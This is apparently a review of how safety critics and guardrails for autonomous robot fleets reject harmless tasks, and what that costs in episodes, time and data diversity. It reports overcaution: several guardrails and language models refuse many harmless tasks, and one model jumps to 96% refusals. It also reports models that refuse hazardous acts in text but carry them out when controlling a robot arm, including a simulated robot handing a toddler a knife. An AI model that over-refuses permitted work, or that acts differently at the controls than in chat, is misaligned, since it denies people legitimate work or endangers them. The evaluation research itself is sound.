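Some newer critics reject far more harmless tasks than AutoRT's critic did, and others reject far fewer. In 2026 tests, rejection rates for harmless tasks ranged from under 2% to 91%, compared with 12% for AutoRT's critic in ordinary scenes. The new rates all come from simulations with tasks fixed in advance, not from robots collecting data, but they still show fleet operators which design choices lead critics to reject harmless tasks.

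### Six guardrails on the same 300 tasks

The widest range comes from Wang and colleagues' October 2026 comparison of six guardrails in simulated homes. A guardrail does the same job as a safety critic, but it can also step in after the robot has a plan or has begun to move. The robot agent was the same in every test. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, turned each instruction into a sequence of basic actions, which a simulator carried out.

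Two of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, are models fine-tuned to tell safe content from unsafe. MADRA has several language-model agents debate each instruction. RoboGuard translates general safety rules into logical conditions for the scene and checks the plan against them. AgentSpec and RoboSafe check every action just before the robot performs it. AgentSpec uses fixed rules, while RoboSafe uses conditions that a language model generates. Wang and colleagues ran Llama Guard and EMBGuard in four versions each, reading either the instruction or the finished plan, with or without the camera image.

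Llama Guard rejected the fewest safe tasks. When it read both the instruction and the image, it rejected 5 of 300 (1.7%). RoboSafe rejected 273 (91%).

The agent completed 64.8% of tasks with no guardrail, so rejecting a task doesn't always mean losing a completed one. If a guardrail rejects a share *f* of safe tasks, regardless of whether the agent would have succeeded at them, completion should fall to 64.8% × (1 − *f*). The last column below applies that formula.

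| Guardrail and what it reads | Safe tasks rejected | Safe tasks completed | Completion expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 0% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec, each action | 3.4% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Llama Guard, plan and image | 11.7% | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| EMBGuard, plan and image | 19.4% | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama Guard, plan only | 21.7% | 53.0% | 50.7% |
| EMBGuard, plan only | 31.1% | 45.8% | 44.6% |
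| RoboSafe, each action | 91.0% | 11.3% | 5.8% |

For every guardrail except RoboSafe, the formula comes within about two percentage points of the measured rate. Rejections therefore account for nearly all of the work lost with these guardrails, and the rejected tasks were not mainly ones that would have failed anyway.

RoboSafe did better than the formula predicts because it can propose a corrective action and let the agent continue. It let only 27 of the 300 tasks run without intervening, yet the agent completed 34, so at least 7 completions came after an intervention. AutoRT, by contrast, drops any task its critic rejects.

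The guardrails that spared more safe tasks generally also gave weaker protection against hazardous ones.

### Instructions, plans and single actions

Llama Guard rejected 2.7% of safe tasks when it read only the instruction and 21.7% when it read only the plan. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. For example, a request to make a salad sounds mild, but the plan tells the robot to pick up a knife and slice something. The gap persisted when they replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner. Llama Guard rejected 2.7% of safe tasks from instructions and 18.4% from plans, and EMBGuard rejected 18.1% and 26.8%.

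Adding the camera image when the critics read plans cut Llama Guard's false-rejection rate by almost half and EMBGuard's by more than a third. When Llama Guard read instructions, adding the image prevented only about three false rejections in 300 tasks, too few to be strong evidence that it helps.

The figures for instructions are the closer match to AutoRT, whose critic screens tasks before the movements are planned. They still don't show that a modern critic would reject only 2% or 3% of a fleet's acceptable tasks. AutoRT's 12% includes tasks that the critic wrongly rejected as impossible, whereas Wang and colleagues' guardrails check only for safety. Llama Guard also didn't have to enforce a constitution like AutoRT's, which bans all sharp and electrical objects. EMBGuard's 18.1% shows that a guardrail can reject many harmless tasks from the instruction alone.

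A guardrail that checks every action has more chances to raise a false alarm. If a task takes ten actions and each check independently has a 21% chance of a false alarm, the guardrail would stop about 91% of tasks, because 0.79¹⁰ is about 0.09. But AgentSpec also checks every action and stopped only 3.4% of tasks, so the number of checks can't fully explain RoboSafe's false alarms. Wang and colleagues blame its generated conditions, which they consider too sensitive in harmless situations.

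The false-rejection rate of a check that runs after planning starts also depends on the planner. On the same set of tasks, RoboSafe's rate fell from 91% to 75% when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the planner. Llama Guard's rates for instructions didn't change, because it checks them before the planner starts. A fleet operator who screens plans or actions would therefore need to measure false rejections again after changing the planner.

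Newer critics did not over-refuse less in this comparison. EMBGuard and RoboSafe, both from 2026, had the two highest rates, while Llama Guard 3 Vision, from 2024, had a lower one.

### Seventy-two models in a simulated hospital room

A robot without a separate critic can also lose harmless tasks if the model that controls it refuses them. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) measured this for 72 language models. Each model played a robot in a room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. It received a written description of the room and eleven skills it could use, such as picking up an object. It had to answer an instruction with a command or a refusal.

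The researchers started with 270 harmful instructions, such as one to ignore a sounding emergency alarm. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one as a harmless instruction of similar length and structure. Each rewrite had to replace the harmful verb with an acceptable action that the robot could complete in one to four steps, not just add "do not". These pairs make it harder for a model to score well by refusing everything that mentions patients or medicine.

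On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions. Forty-four of the 72 refused less than 10%, and only one, the small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, refused more than half (57.0%). The average is almost the same as AutoRT's rate only by coincidence. The models' rates varied widely, and none of the models was acting as a critic screening tasks for another system.

GPT-5.4 also graded the responses, on a scale from 1 for full compliance to 5 for a refusal that invents a violation. Only grades of 4 and 5 counted as over-refusal, which left out models that got a 3 for doing part of the task or asking a person for needless confirmation. Robots collecting data with little supervision could lose those tasks too, so in this respect 11.9% may underestimate the lost work.

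The figure may be too high in another respect. Each harmless instruction closely resembled a harmful one and was set around vulnerable people, which should make it harder to judge than "pick up the sponge". The researchers also turned off extended reasoning in nearly all the models, but a fleet operator could leave it on.

Some of the most cautious models came from Anthropic and Google. Over-refusal rose in the latest Claude generation tested, with Claude Opus 4.6 refusing 33.5% of the harmless instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing 25.9%. Later Gemini models refused much less than Gemini 2.5 Flash (46.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (34.4%). All of these models date from April 2026 or earlier, and both companies have since replaced them.

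Nakao and Takemoto also tried adding a general reminder to be responsible and avoid harmful content to the 17 models that had most often carried out harmful instructions. Over-refusal rose in nine models, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. Most of the changes were modest, but MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, went from refusing 7.0% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%. The same reminder in a critic's prompt could have little effect with one model but cause another to reject almost all harmless tasks.

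### Why only one study finds a trade-off

Wang and colleagues found that stronger protection usually came with more false rejections, but Nakao and Takemoto found no such pattern across their 72 models. They compared each model's over-refusal rate with its violation rate, the share of harmful instructions to which it responded unethically. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.099, so a model's rank on one rate was almost no help in predicting its rank on the other.

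Wang and colleagues kept the agent fixed and varied the guardrail, so their results largely reflect how readily each guardrail intervenes. Nakao and Takemoto used no guardrail and varied the model, which also affects how well the robot's controller understands instructions.

Suppose a weak model refuses 30 of 100 harmless instructions and carries out 60 of 100 harmful ones, while a better model refuses 10 of the harmless instructions and carries out 20 of the harmful ones. Switching to the better model reduces both errors, but making either model more cautious reduces harmful actions and increases refusals of harmless tasks. In a group with many models of each kind, differences in quality can hide the effect of caution.

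Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fits this explanation. It had the highest over-refusal rate of any model in the study and, like every other Llama model tested, a violation rate above 60%. It was bad at telling harmless instructions from harmful ones, rather than giving up harmless tasks in exchange for safety.

The trade-off reappeared when Nakao and Takemoto compared models from the same developer, which are more alike. Among seven Claude models, the correlation between the two errors was −0.893, so the models with the fewest violations tended to refuse the most harmless instructions. Among seven Gemini models, it was −0.821. These results are only suggestive because each family had just seven models, and the researchers analyzed these two families separately only after noticing high refusal rates in some of their models. They also did not correct for running many tests.

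The two studies are compatible. A fleet operator who replaces a poor critic with a better one can keep more harmless tasks without letting more hazards through. Once the operator has chosen a model, making it stricter will usually block more harmless tasks.

### Refusing in text and refusing at the controls

Nakao and Takemoto's models received no camera images and moved no robot arm, which matters because the same model can behave very differently when it controls a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (October 2026) gave seven recent models five hazardous tasks, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. For each model and task, they changed only how the model responded.

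| What the model did | Hazardous requests refused |
|---|---|
| Gave a user written instructions | 73% |
| Wrote a plan after learning that it controlled a robot | 84% |
| Wrote code for a simulated robot | 25% |
| Moved a simulated gripper, using camera images | 19% |
| Set a simulated arm's joint angles, using camera images | 19% |

The gap remained in a version where the researchers gave the models that moved the gripper the same list of objects as the models that wrote plans, so failing to recognise objects doesn't fully explain it. For three of the tasks, the models refused 172 of 210 requests for a written plan but refused none when they controlled the gripper.

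The results on a physical robot were similar. Six of the models refused 18% of the 612 trials in which they controlled the gripper's position. Three of them also had 252 trials in which they set joint angles directly, and they refused 41% of these, compared with 31% in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol refused nothing on the physical robot, although it had refused every request in text.

AutoRT's critic does a job closer to the study's text conditions. The study gives some reason to keep screening separate from control, since a model may object in writing to a task that it would carry out as the robot. But testing the critic in text is weak evidence of how a model would behave if it both chose the movements and decided whether to refuse, including how often it would reject harmless tasks. A model that refuses fewer hazardous tasks when controlling the robot might also refuse fewer harmless ones. Sun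 and colleagues could not measure this because they tested only tasks they considered unsafe.

One of the five tasks, stabbing a baby doll lying beside a loaf of bread, is debatable. The models refused it in 70 of 118 trials on the physical robot when they controlled the gripper. Sun and colleagues count these refusals as correct but acknowledge that stabbing a doll is not intrinsically violent. Labellers who cared only about injury might call some of them false rejections.

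The reasons the models gave also suggest how harmless tasks could be lost. In 35 of the 69 doll refusals that came before the arm moved, the model's reason was that the doll might be a real infant. In another 22, the model objected to what the act represented. In the joint-angle trials, GPT-6 Astra refused half of the toaster tasks because it could not verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool. That doubt was reasonable with a screwdriver involved, but it could lead a model to refuse to wipe the toaster clean.

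*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026), a study from Anthropic, found a similar gap between text and control when it tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. In text, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The scenarios were meant to provoke failures, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The headline results cover harmful actions and false reports, but not how often the models refused harmless tasks.

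Parada (2026) presents Google DeepMind's newest robotics release, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. That summary gives no false-rejection rate, so it is unclear whether any safety gain comes from recognising hazards better or from refusing more of everything.

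## How many episodes does a fleet lose to rejections?

AutoRT's fleet probably lost few episodes to its critic, because a robot needs only one task per turn and the proposer offers several. Ahn and colleagues did not report how often the critic rejected every proposal, but the loss could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5% of turns, depending on how strongly rejections cluster in particular scenes. The fleet lost far more episodes to failed attempts, since the robots failed at about 77% of the tasks they tried.

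### One surviving task is enough

Suppose the critic rejects each proposal with probability *r*, and each verdict is independent of the others. The chance that it rejects all *n* proposals is then

*r*ⁿ

In the audit of ordinary scenes, the critic rejected 45 of 259 tasks, so *r* is about 17%. Scripted picking starts with three proposals, and the critic would reject all three about once in 190 turns. Teleoperation and RT-2 start with ten, and the critic would reject all ten about once in 40 million turns. At the 40% rejection rate of the hazardous scenes, a robot with three proposals would lose 6% of its turns, and a robot with ten would lose one in 10,000.

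Over-refusal causes only part of this loss, because the 17% includes correct rejections. A perfect critic would have rejected only the 31 unacceptable tasks, and at that rate would still have lost about 0.2% of turns with three proposals.

A robot can also have no task when the critic accepts its proposals but assigns them to a different collect policy. In the critic's worked examples, "pick toy" goes to RT-2, so a robot that had drawn scripted picking couldn't do that task. If the critic sent 30% of accepted tasks to another policy, a robot with three proposals would have nothing to do in 7.5% of its turns. That loss would be much bigger than the one from rejections, but Ahn and colleagues do not report how often it happened.

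### Scenes where every proposal fails

The verdicts on a scene's proposals are unlikely to be independent, because the proposals all involve the same few objects. One knife on the table could lead a critic that receives the camera image to reject every task there, though AutoRT's text-only critic would reject only tasks that mention the knife. A more likely problem in an office is a desk where the five listed objects are a laptop, a monitor, a keyboard, a phone and a cable, because the rule on electrical objects forbids picking up any of them.

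The critic rejected nine of the ten tasks proposed for the scene with the scissors and fire extinguisher, and eight of those nine involved one or both of these objects. It accepted only turning the extinguisher to check its label. That one task would have been enough for the robot to continue, but if the proposer had offered only three of the ten tasks, chosen at random, there would have been a 70% chance of the critic rejecting all three.

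To see how much clustering matters, suppose the critic rejects every task in 5% of scenes. It must then reject about 13% of tasks in the other scenes to keep the overall rejection rate at 17%. The table compares this case with independent verdicts and with milder clustering, in which the rejection rate varies from scene to scene (a beta distribution with ρ = 0.1, the value used earlier for the confidence intervals).

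| Assumption | All 3 proposals rejected | All 10 proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verdicts | 0.5% | 1 in 40 million |
| Rejection rate varies moderately between scenes | 1.4% | 0.01% |
| 5% of scenes wholly blocked | 5.2% | 5.0% |

Asking for more proposals helps a great deal in the first two cases and hardly at all in the third.

The 5% is hypothetical, but the audit does limit how many scenes could have been blocked. Since AutoRT requests at least three tasks per scene, 45 rejections could have blocked at most 15 of the 64 scenes, or 23%, and only if every rejection fell in a blocked scene. Finding the actual number would require counts for each scene, but Ahn and colleagues published only the totals.

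### Time spent checking, driving and resetting

A critic also takes time to run, and AutoRT's robots stand still while they wait for a model to respond. Ahn and colleagues report no timings. Wang and colleagues timed each guardrail on safe tasks in simulated homes, excluding the time used by the planner and the simulator.

| Type of guardrail | Time per episode |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules (AgentSpec) | about 0 s |
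| Small fine-tuned classifiers (Llama Guard, EMBGuard) | 0.12–0.60 s |
| Rules that a language model adapts to the scene (RoboGuard) | 7.59 s |
| Debate between several agents (MADRA) | 9.72 s |
| Language-model reasoning before every action (RoboSafe) | 22.81 s |

A safety check reduces throughput more when episodes are short. If a check takes *t* seconds and the rest of the cycle takes *T*, throughput falls by *t*/(*T* + *t*). With Zetta-RSR, Zheng and colleagues needed about six hours on four robots to collect 600 accepted recordings, or about 144 seconds of robot time per recording. Adding a 0.6-second check to that cycle would cut throughput by 0.4%, and a 22.8-second check would cut it by 14%.

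Safety checks reduce throughput more when tasks are short. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes QT-Opt, an earlier system in which seven arms made more than 580,000 grasp attempts in roughly 800 robot-hours, or about one every five seconds of robot time. A 22.8-second check before each grasp would have cut its throughput by 82%.

A slow critic can save time by judging proposals in random order and stopping at the first acceptable one. MADRA debates one instruction at a time, so judging all ten proposals would take it about 97 seconds. Stopping early would reduce that to 1.2 checks on average at AutoRT's rejection rate, and each acceptable task would still have the same chance of selection. AutoRT instead puts the whole list into a single prompt.

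When the critic rejects everything at a scene, a mobile robot can drive to another and start again. If 5% of scenes were blocked this way, a fleet would make about 55 wasted stops for every 1,000 episodes. If each stop wasted a minute (a guess, since Ahn and colleagues report no driving times), the stops would add an average of about three seconds per episode, or 2% of a 144-second cycle.

Some of AutoRT's robots stayed in one place and repeatedly proposed and attempted tasks there, so they could not leave a scene where the critic objected to everything within reach. Such a robot could go on losing turns until the proposer found something new or a person changed the objects. Once a day, the AutoRT team swapped the extra objects it had scattered around the buildings.

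Moving on to a new scene can also save human time. Ahn and colleagues found that teleoperation throughput rose slightly with AutoRT because a robot could drive to a new scene instead of waiting for someone to reset the old one.

Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) concluded in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* that a reset procedure needs significant human monitoring even if it fails only 1% of the time. In one of their tasks, a robot hung an oven mitt on a hook, and about once in 100 attempts the mitt jammed under the hook or fell out of reach. They solved the problem by tying a string to the mitt so the robot could pull it back.

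Newer systems automate more of this work. In *RADAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model plans each task and how to undo it at the same time. If the robot fails to restore the scene, the system keeps the successful recording and plans a new task for the scene as it now stands. A fixed robot could handle a blocked scene similarly, by moving the objects it is allowed to touch, but only if the critic accepts at least one such task.

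### Failed attempts cost far more

AutoRT recorded about 77,000 episodes over seven months. The last two columns below are estimates from the published success rates.

| Collect policy | Episodes | Success rate | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking | 73,293 | 21% | 15,400 | 57,900 |
| Teleoperation | 3,060 | 82% | 2,500 | 550 |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% | 44 | 890 |
| Total | 77,289 | 23% | 17,900 | 59,300 |

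If the critic's verdicts were independent and every turn had only three proposals, the fleet would have lost about 400 further turns to rejections. With 5% of scenes blocked, it would have lost about 4,200. Failed attempts outnumber those 4,200 turns by 14 to 1. At AutoRT's overall success rate, the 4,200 turns would have added only about 1,000 successful episodes to the 17,900 it collected.

A failed attempt can still provide useful training data. Yin and colleagues collected messy, unsupervised robot play to train PlayWorld, a model that predicts video of what will happen when a robot acts. The model predicted missed grasps more accurately after training on six hours of this play than after training on six hours of human demonstrations. A turn lost to a rejection produces no recording, so for a fleet that trains such a model, the critic accounts for somewhat more of the loss than a count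 of successes suggests.

### What changes as policies improve?

By 2026, several systems succeeded far more often than AutoRT, though on small sets of fixed tasks. Zetta-RSR's success rate on five tasks rose from 33% to 83% over three rounds of collection and training. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) raised the average success rate on four tasks from 24% to 78% by training on data from four robot workstations, and to 88% by adding skills for recovering from mistakes. These rates come from tests of the trained policies, whereas *Mulligan* (2026) reports success during collection. Its robots, with a person ready to take over, completed 98% of new episodes on three precise tasks, such as threading a nut.

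Higher success rates can directly raise throughput. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that two rounds of training raised throughput for putting a beaker in a refrigerator from 10 to 42 successful tasks per hour. They attribute the gains across their tasks mainly to higher success rates.

A critic that blocks 5.2% of turns removes 5.2% of successful episodes, however good the policy is. But as failures become rarer, blocked turns make up a larger share of the episodes the fleet loses. The table shows this for 1,000 turns with three proposals each, again assuming that the critic blocks 5% of scenes completely.

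| Success rate when the robot attempts a task | Turns blocked | Attempts failed | Attempts succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (AutoRT) | 52 | 728 | 220 |
| 83% (Zetta-RSR, in tests) | 52 | 163 | 785 |
| 98% (*Mulligan*, with human help) | 52 | 19 | 929 |

The critic would account for 7% of unproductive turns at AutoRT's success rate and 73% at a 98% success rate. But if rejections were independent, the critic would block only about 5 turns in 1,000, and failures would outnumber blocked turns by four to one even at the higher success rate. Blocked scenes would therefore be worth counting in a fleet with very reliable policies, even if they hardly mattered in AutoRT.

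These success rates might not hold for a fleet like AutoRT's. The newer systems practised the same tasks repeatedly at prepared workstations, whereas AutoRT's robots faced new objects and scenes. RT-2 succeeded so rarely in those conditions that the team ran it less often.

### Why teleoperated turns are worth more

Teleoperation produced only 4% of AutoRT's episodes but about 14% of its successes. A teleoperated attempt was almost four times as likely to succeed as a scripted one, so losing one matters more. It also takes up a supervisor's time, the fleet's scarcest resource, because each supervisor watched three to eight robots but could steer only one at a time. Ahn and colleagues kept the pace of teleoperation at least as fast as it would be with one person per robot, even if that meant helping the autonomous robots less often.

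Later systems use people's time more efficiently. In Zetta-RSR, one person supervising four robots spent about 36 seconds per accepted recording, compared with 6.4 minutes of working time for each human demonstration. In HELP, two people supervise twelve robots. One takes over remotely when a robot needs help, while the other watches the robots and resets the scenes. But skilled teleoperators remain scarce, and Zhai and colleagues report that training one often takes weeks or months.

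The unusual tasks that AutoRT requests for teleoperation give the critic more reasons to reject them, but it would rarely reject all ten proposals for a scene unless the whole scene was blocked. The supervisor is more likely to lose time refusing unacceptable tasks that the critic accepts. If each prompt in the audit produced the number of tasks it specified, only about ten of the 64 scenes had ten proposals, or roughly 100 tasks in all. Since all 14 of the unacceptable tasks that the critic missed were among these, at least one in seven of the tasks that reached a teleoperator was probably unacceptable.

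False rejections cost teleoperation few turns, but they do change which of the ten tasks the operator might be asked to demonstrate.

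## What do rejections do to the diversity of the data?

Rejections can remove a whole kind of task from a fleet's data with little effect on the number of episodes. When the critic rejects a task, the robot usually attempts another from the same list, so the fleet loses few turns. But the critic's rules apply to particular objects and motions, which creates a selection effect. A rule against sharp objects, for example, affects every task with scissors, so the fleet records fewer episodes with scissors and more with objects such as sponges.

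### Losing 12% evenly, or losing one category

Suppose a fleet collects 10,000 episodes, and the acceptable proposals divide evenly among 25 kinds of object, three of which are electrical (phones, chargers and lamps). The critic rejects 12% of acceptable tasks, about AutoRT's rate in ordinary scenes, and the robot replaces each rejected task with another acceptable one.

If the critic rejects 12% of the tasks for every kind of object, the replacements restore the original mix. If it rejects every electrical task and nothing else, the rate is again 12%, because 3 of 25 kinds are electrical, but the fleet has no electrical data at all. In general, a kind of object that makes up a share *p* of the acceptable proposals ends up with this share of the episodes:

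*p* × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *R*)

Here *r* is the critic's rejection rate for that kind and *R* is its overall rate.

| What the critic rejects | Episodes for each electrical kind | Episodes for each other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 400 |
| 12% of every kind | 400 | 400 |
| 50% of electrical tasks, 6.8% of the rest | 227 | 424 |
| All electrical tasks, none of the rest | 0 | 455 |

The last three rows have the same rejection rate and number of episodes (10,000). The formula treats replacements as random draws from all the proposals, but in AutoRT a replacement comes from the same scene as the rejected task, so a rejected phone task would probably be replaced by a task with another object on that desk.

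AutoRT's real losses probably lie between the even case and the last row, because only some of its rules name object types. Ahn and colleagues did not list the objects in the 28 acceptable tasks that the critic rejected, so nobody outside the project can calculate the shares.

Even a recorded false-rejection rate of zero wouldn't rule out a missing category if the labellers or the proposer followed the constitution.

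### What AutoRT's diversity scores can detect

Ahn and colleagues made diversity their main measure of success and scored it in two ways, one for instructions and one for images.

To measure the diversity of instructions, the AutoRT paper used a language model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that places instructions with similar meanings close together. It then averaged the distances between embeddings. Two unrelated instructions lie about √2, or 1.414, apart, which the paper gives as the optimum. AutoRT's instructions scored 1.100 or 1.137, depending on which vision-language model described the scenes. The hand-designed tasks behind RT-1, an earlier Google robot model, scored 1.073.

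AutoRT's scores describe the tasks left after the critic's screening. The paper gives no score for the tasks before screening, so the critic's effect on the score is unknown. Even a before-and-after comparison could easily miss a lost category. In the example above, suppose two instructions about the same kind of object are 0.80 apart on average, and two about different kinds are 1.15 apart. The average distance is 1.136 with all 25 kinds and 1.134 without the three electrical ones. AutoRT's score changed by almost twenty times that difference when the team switched the model that described the scenes. If the lost instructions resembled the remaining ones, losing them would raise the average.

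For images, the team made an embedding from the first and last frames of each episode. They sorted embeddings into 1,000 clusters and scored a new episode by its distance from the nearest cluster centre, so a high score means the episode looks unlike earlier data. Data from all three of AutoRT's collect policies scored higher than RT-1's data, and teleoperated episodes scored highest.

This score can't show that a category is missing either, because it applies only to episodes that exist. If no robot handles scissors, there are no scissors images to score, and the remaining episodes can still look very novel. The score also leaves out everything between the first and last frames, so it gives little information about missing motions.

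More recent work often uses the Vendi score, which *VendiRL* (2025) describes as the effective number of dissimilar items in a sample. It is calculated by dividing a similarity matrix by the number of items, then taking the exponential of the entropy of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues. If the 25 kinds of object were completely unlike each other and all the tasks within a kind were identical, the score would fall from 25 to 22 when the electrical objects disappeared. That drop is much easier to notice than a change from 1.136 to 1.134, though the score alone wouldn't be enough to identify what was missing.

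The sample that the score covers also matters. *DiscoDemo* (2026) compared seven ways of generating robot demonstrations. On every task, the variety of the whole training set predicted the trained policy's success at least as well as the variety of motions from one fixed starting scene did. With only seven generators, the individual correlations are noisy.

### How much did autonomously collected data help?

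Ahn and colleagues trained an existing RT-1 model further on an equal mix of its original data and AutoRT data. They tested it on two skills that RT-1 had performed poorly.

| Model | Picking from different heights | Wiping |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 0 of 24 | 1 of 10 |
| RT-1 with AutoRT data | 3 of 24 | 3 of 10 |
| RT-1 with only the teleoperated AutoRT data | 0 of 24 | 2 of 10 |

The team called this a sanity check, and the results can't support much more than that. The first two models made 48 picking attempts between them, and all three successes came from the retrained model. If the new data had made no difference, that would happen by chance about 12% of the time. For wiping, a split at least as favourable to the retrained model would occur 29% of the time. The experiment also had no version trained on data that the critic had not screened, so it can't show whether rejections helped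 or hurt.

In 2024, Mirchandani and colleagues let policies trained on human demonstrations collect their own data, then added the successful attempts to the training set. This typically raised success rates by about 10%. Adding a few more human demonstrations usually helped more than adding even ten times as much autonomous data. Much of the autonomous data was redundant, and giving extra weight to unusual states produced inconsistent results.

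That study trained each policy from scratch on a single task, so it did not measure how much variety across tasks helps. Later systems that started from large pretrained models, such as Zetta-RSR, have improved far more through repeated collection.

In PlayWorld, varied training data improved video predictions most for mishaps that human demonstrations rarely contain. The paper compared a model trained on six hours of robot play with one trained on six hours of human demonstrations, testing both on more than 500 clips. Their visual errors were almost equal for successful actions (0.082 for play and 0.084 for demonstrations). The model trained on play had lower errors for missed grasps (0.066 versus 0.080) and sliding objects (0.077 versus 0.090).

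Variety alone was less useful. Yin and colleagues also asked people to play freely with the objects by teleoperating the robot. The video model trained on that data was the worst at predicting how well robot policies would perform. The researchers suggest that training on behaviour unlike anything a policy would do may hurt the model.

PlayWorld's safety filter, with its joint and workspace limits, selects data by position. When an object drifts towards the edge of the robot's reach, the vision-language model generates an instruction to bring it back. The data probably contains few interactions near that edge, but the filter doesn't exclude any kind of object. AutoRT's object rules exclude scissors everywhere in the workspace but don't limit where the robot can handle other objects.

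### A missing category costs more than a thinner one

A simulation study comes closest to measuring how much worse robot models perform when their training data lacks a category. In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained robot models on 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar objects. The best was π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns images and instructions into movements.

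| What π0.5 had to handle | Success with one arm | Success with two arms |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from training | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| New objects from familiar categories | 55.4% | 48.1% |
| Objects from new categories | 26.4% | 18.6% |

Using one arm, the robot had a success rate a few percentage points lower with an unfamiliar mug if it had practised with other mugs. Its success rate fell by more than half when the object belonged to a category it had never practised with. The test tasks differ between the rows, so harder tasks may explain some of the gap.

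Much of the problem was choosing the right object. Wilcox and colleagues counted how often a robot completed the requested task and how often it completed a different task possible in the same scene. The requested task made up 88% of the tasks π0.5 completed in the familiar setting, but 44% when the objects came from new categories.

A fleet may therefore be able to close part of the gap with data that doesn't come from robots. *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a robot model that learned from ordinary images and text alongside robot recordings. It handled unseen objects, most of them from unseen categories, much better than a version trained without the images and text. Wilcox and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-Sol, a general language model, as a robot controller with no training on their tasks. In the two-arm setting, it succeeded at 52.4% of the tasks with new categories, far more than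 π0.5, but it did worse on the familiar tasks.

*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports a smaller penalty. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, kept high success rates with unseen objects, including some from a different category. The test covered only a handful of tasks, so a missing category may matter little when the motion is simple and the instruction clearly identifies the object.

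Removing some of a category's demonstrations seems to reduce performance much less than removing the whole category. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) varied both the number of training objects and the number of demonstrations for each. In a rubbish-disposal task, halving the demonstrations noticeably reduced performance on new objects when there were 4 training objects, but made almost no difference when there were 16. Each extra object also helped less as the number of objects grew.

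Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added objects to PlayWorld's training data. The first third of the objects provided about 70% of the total improvement for unseen fruit and nearly 80% for unseen blocks. By analogy, a critic that rejects half the electrical tasks would do much less damage than one that rejects them all.

Removing data can even help. *ATHENA* (2026) scored training examples by how useful they were to a policy and dropped the least useful. Removing 10% raised average success over 50 simulated tasks from 43.4% to 44.7%. Removing half left the average at 43.4%, though success fell on some precise or long tasks. A safety critic, however, rejects tasks because they look dangerous or impossible, and these are not necessarily the redundant ones.

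### Scenes, objects and motions

The harm from losing a category also depends on what kind of variety is lost with it. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew three training sets of equal size from a collection of more than a million robot recordings. They pretrained models on each set, trained them further on four household tasks, and scored their performance from 0 to 1.

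| Pretraining data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All the recordings from 10% of the scenes | 0.33 |
| The 10% of tasks most relevant to the test | 0.36 |
| A random 10% of the recordings of every task | 0.46 |

The most varied set scored highest even though fewer of its recordings contained the tested skills (59%, against 71% for the set of relevant tasks). Losing scenes was slightly worse than losing tasks, and Shi and colleagues conclude that scenes matter more when conditions change. Their cuts were much harsher than a critic's are likely to be, so the scores are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

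Other work also suggests that scene diversity matters. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people recorded demonstrations with hand-held grippers. The score for pouring water rose from 0.14 with one training environment to 0.74 with sixteen. With sixteen environments, using four objects in each instead of one did not improve the score. *EgoVerse* (2026) found scene diversity to be the most reliable source of improvement for first-person human video, although it measured prediction error and not robot success.

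A fleet with a strict critic keeps a scene as long as the critic approves at least one task at that stop, and loses only certain objects or motions there. If the critic blocks every task in a scene, such as a desk covered in electronics, the fleet loses that scene, and if the critic blocks most such desks, the fleet loses that type of scene as well.

Losing a type of motion from the data may be more serious than losing an object. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated robots did better on unseen tasks after practising on more tasks, provided that the practice tasks called for different ways of solving them. If a rule on scissors removes the only cutting tasks, more practice with cups won't replace the lost motion.

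Some variety in motion can hinder learning, however. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) varied the paths that demonstrators took through the same task. Whether more varied paths helped or hurt depended on how well the policy had mastered the task, and a proficient policy tolerated less variety.

### Does leaving hazards out make the robot safer?

A critic protects people and equipment while the fleet collects data, but the evidence is against the idea that a robot trained only on safe tasks will also behave safely afterwards.

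In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movements, one harmless and one hazardous. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove. They trained robot models only on the harmless versions and then asked them to do both. As the models became better at the harmless tasks, they also became better at the hazardous ones.

The team repeated the test on a real arm with π0 and five families of tasks, using a soft mannequin in place of a baby. After training only on harmless tasks, the robot completed 46.0% of the harmless requests and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. It had learned the necessary movements from the harmless tasks, and it followed the hazardous instructions.

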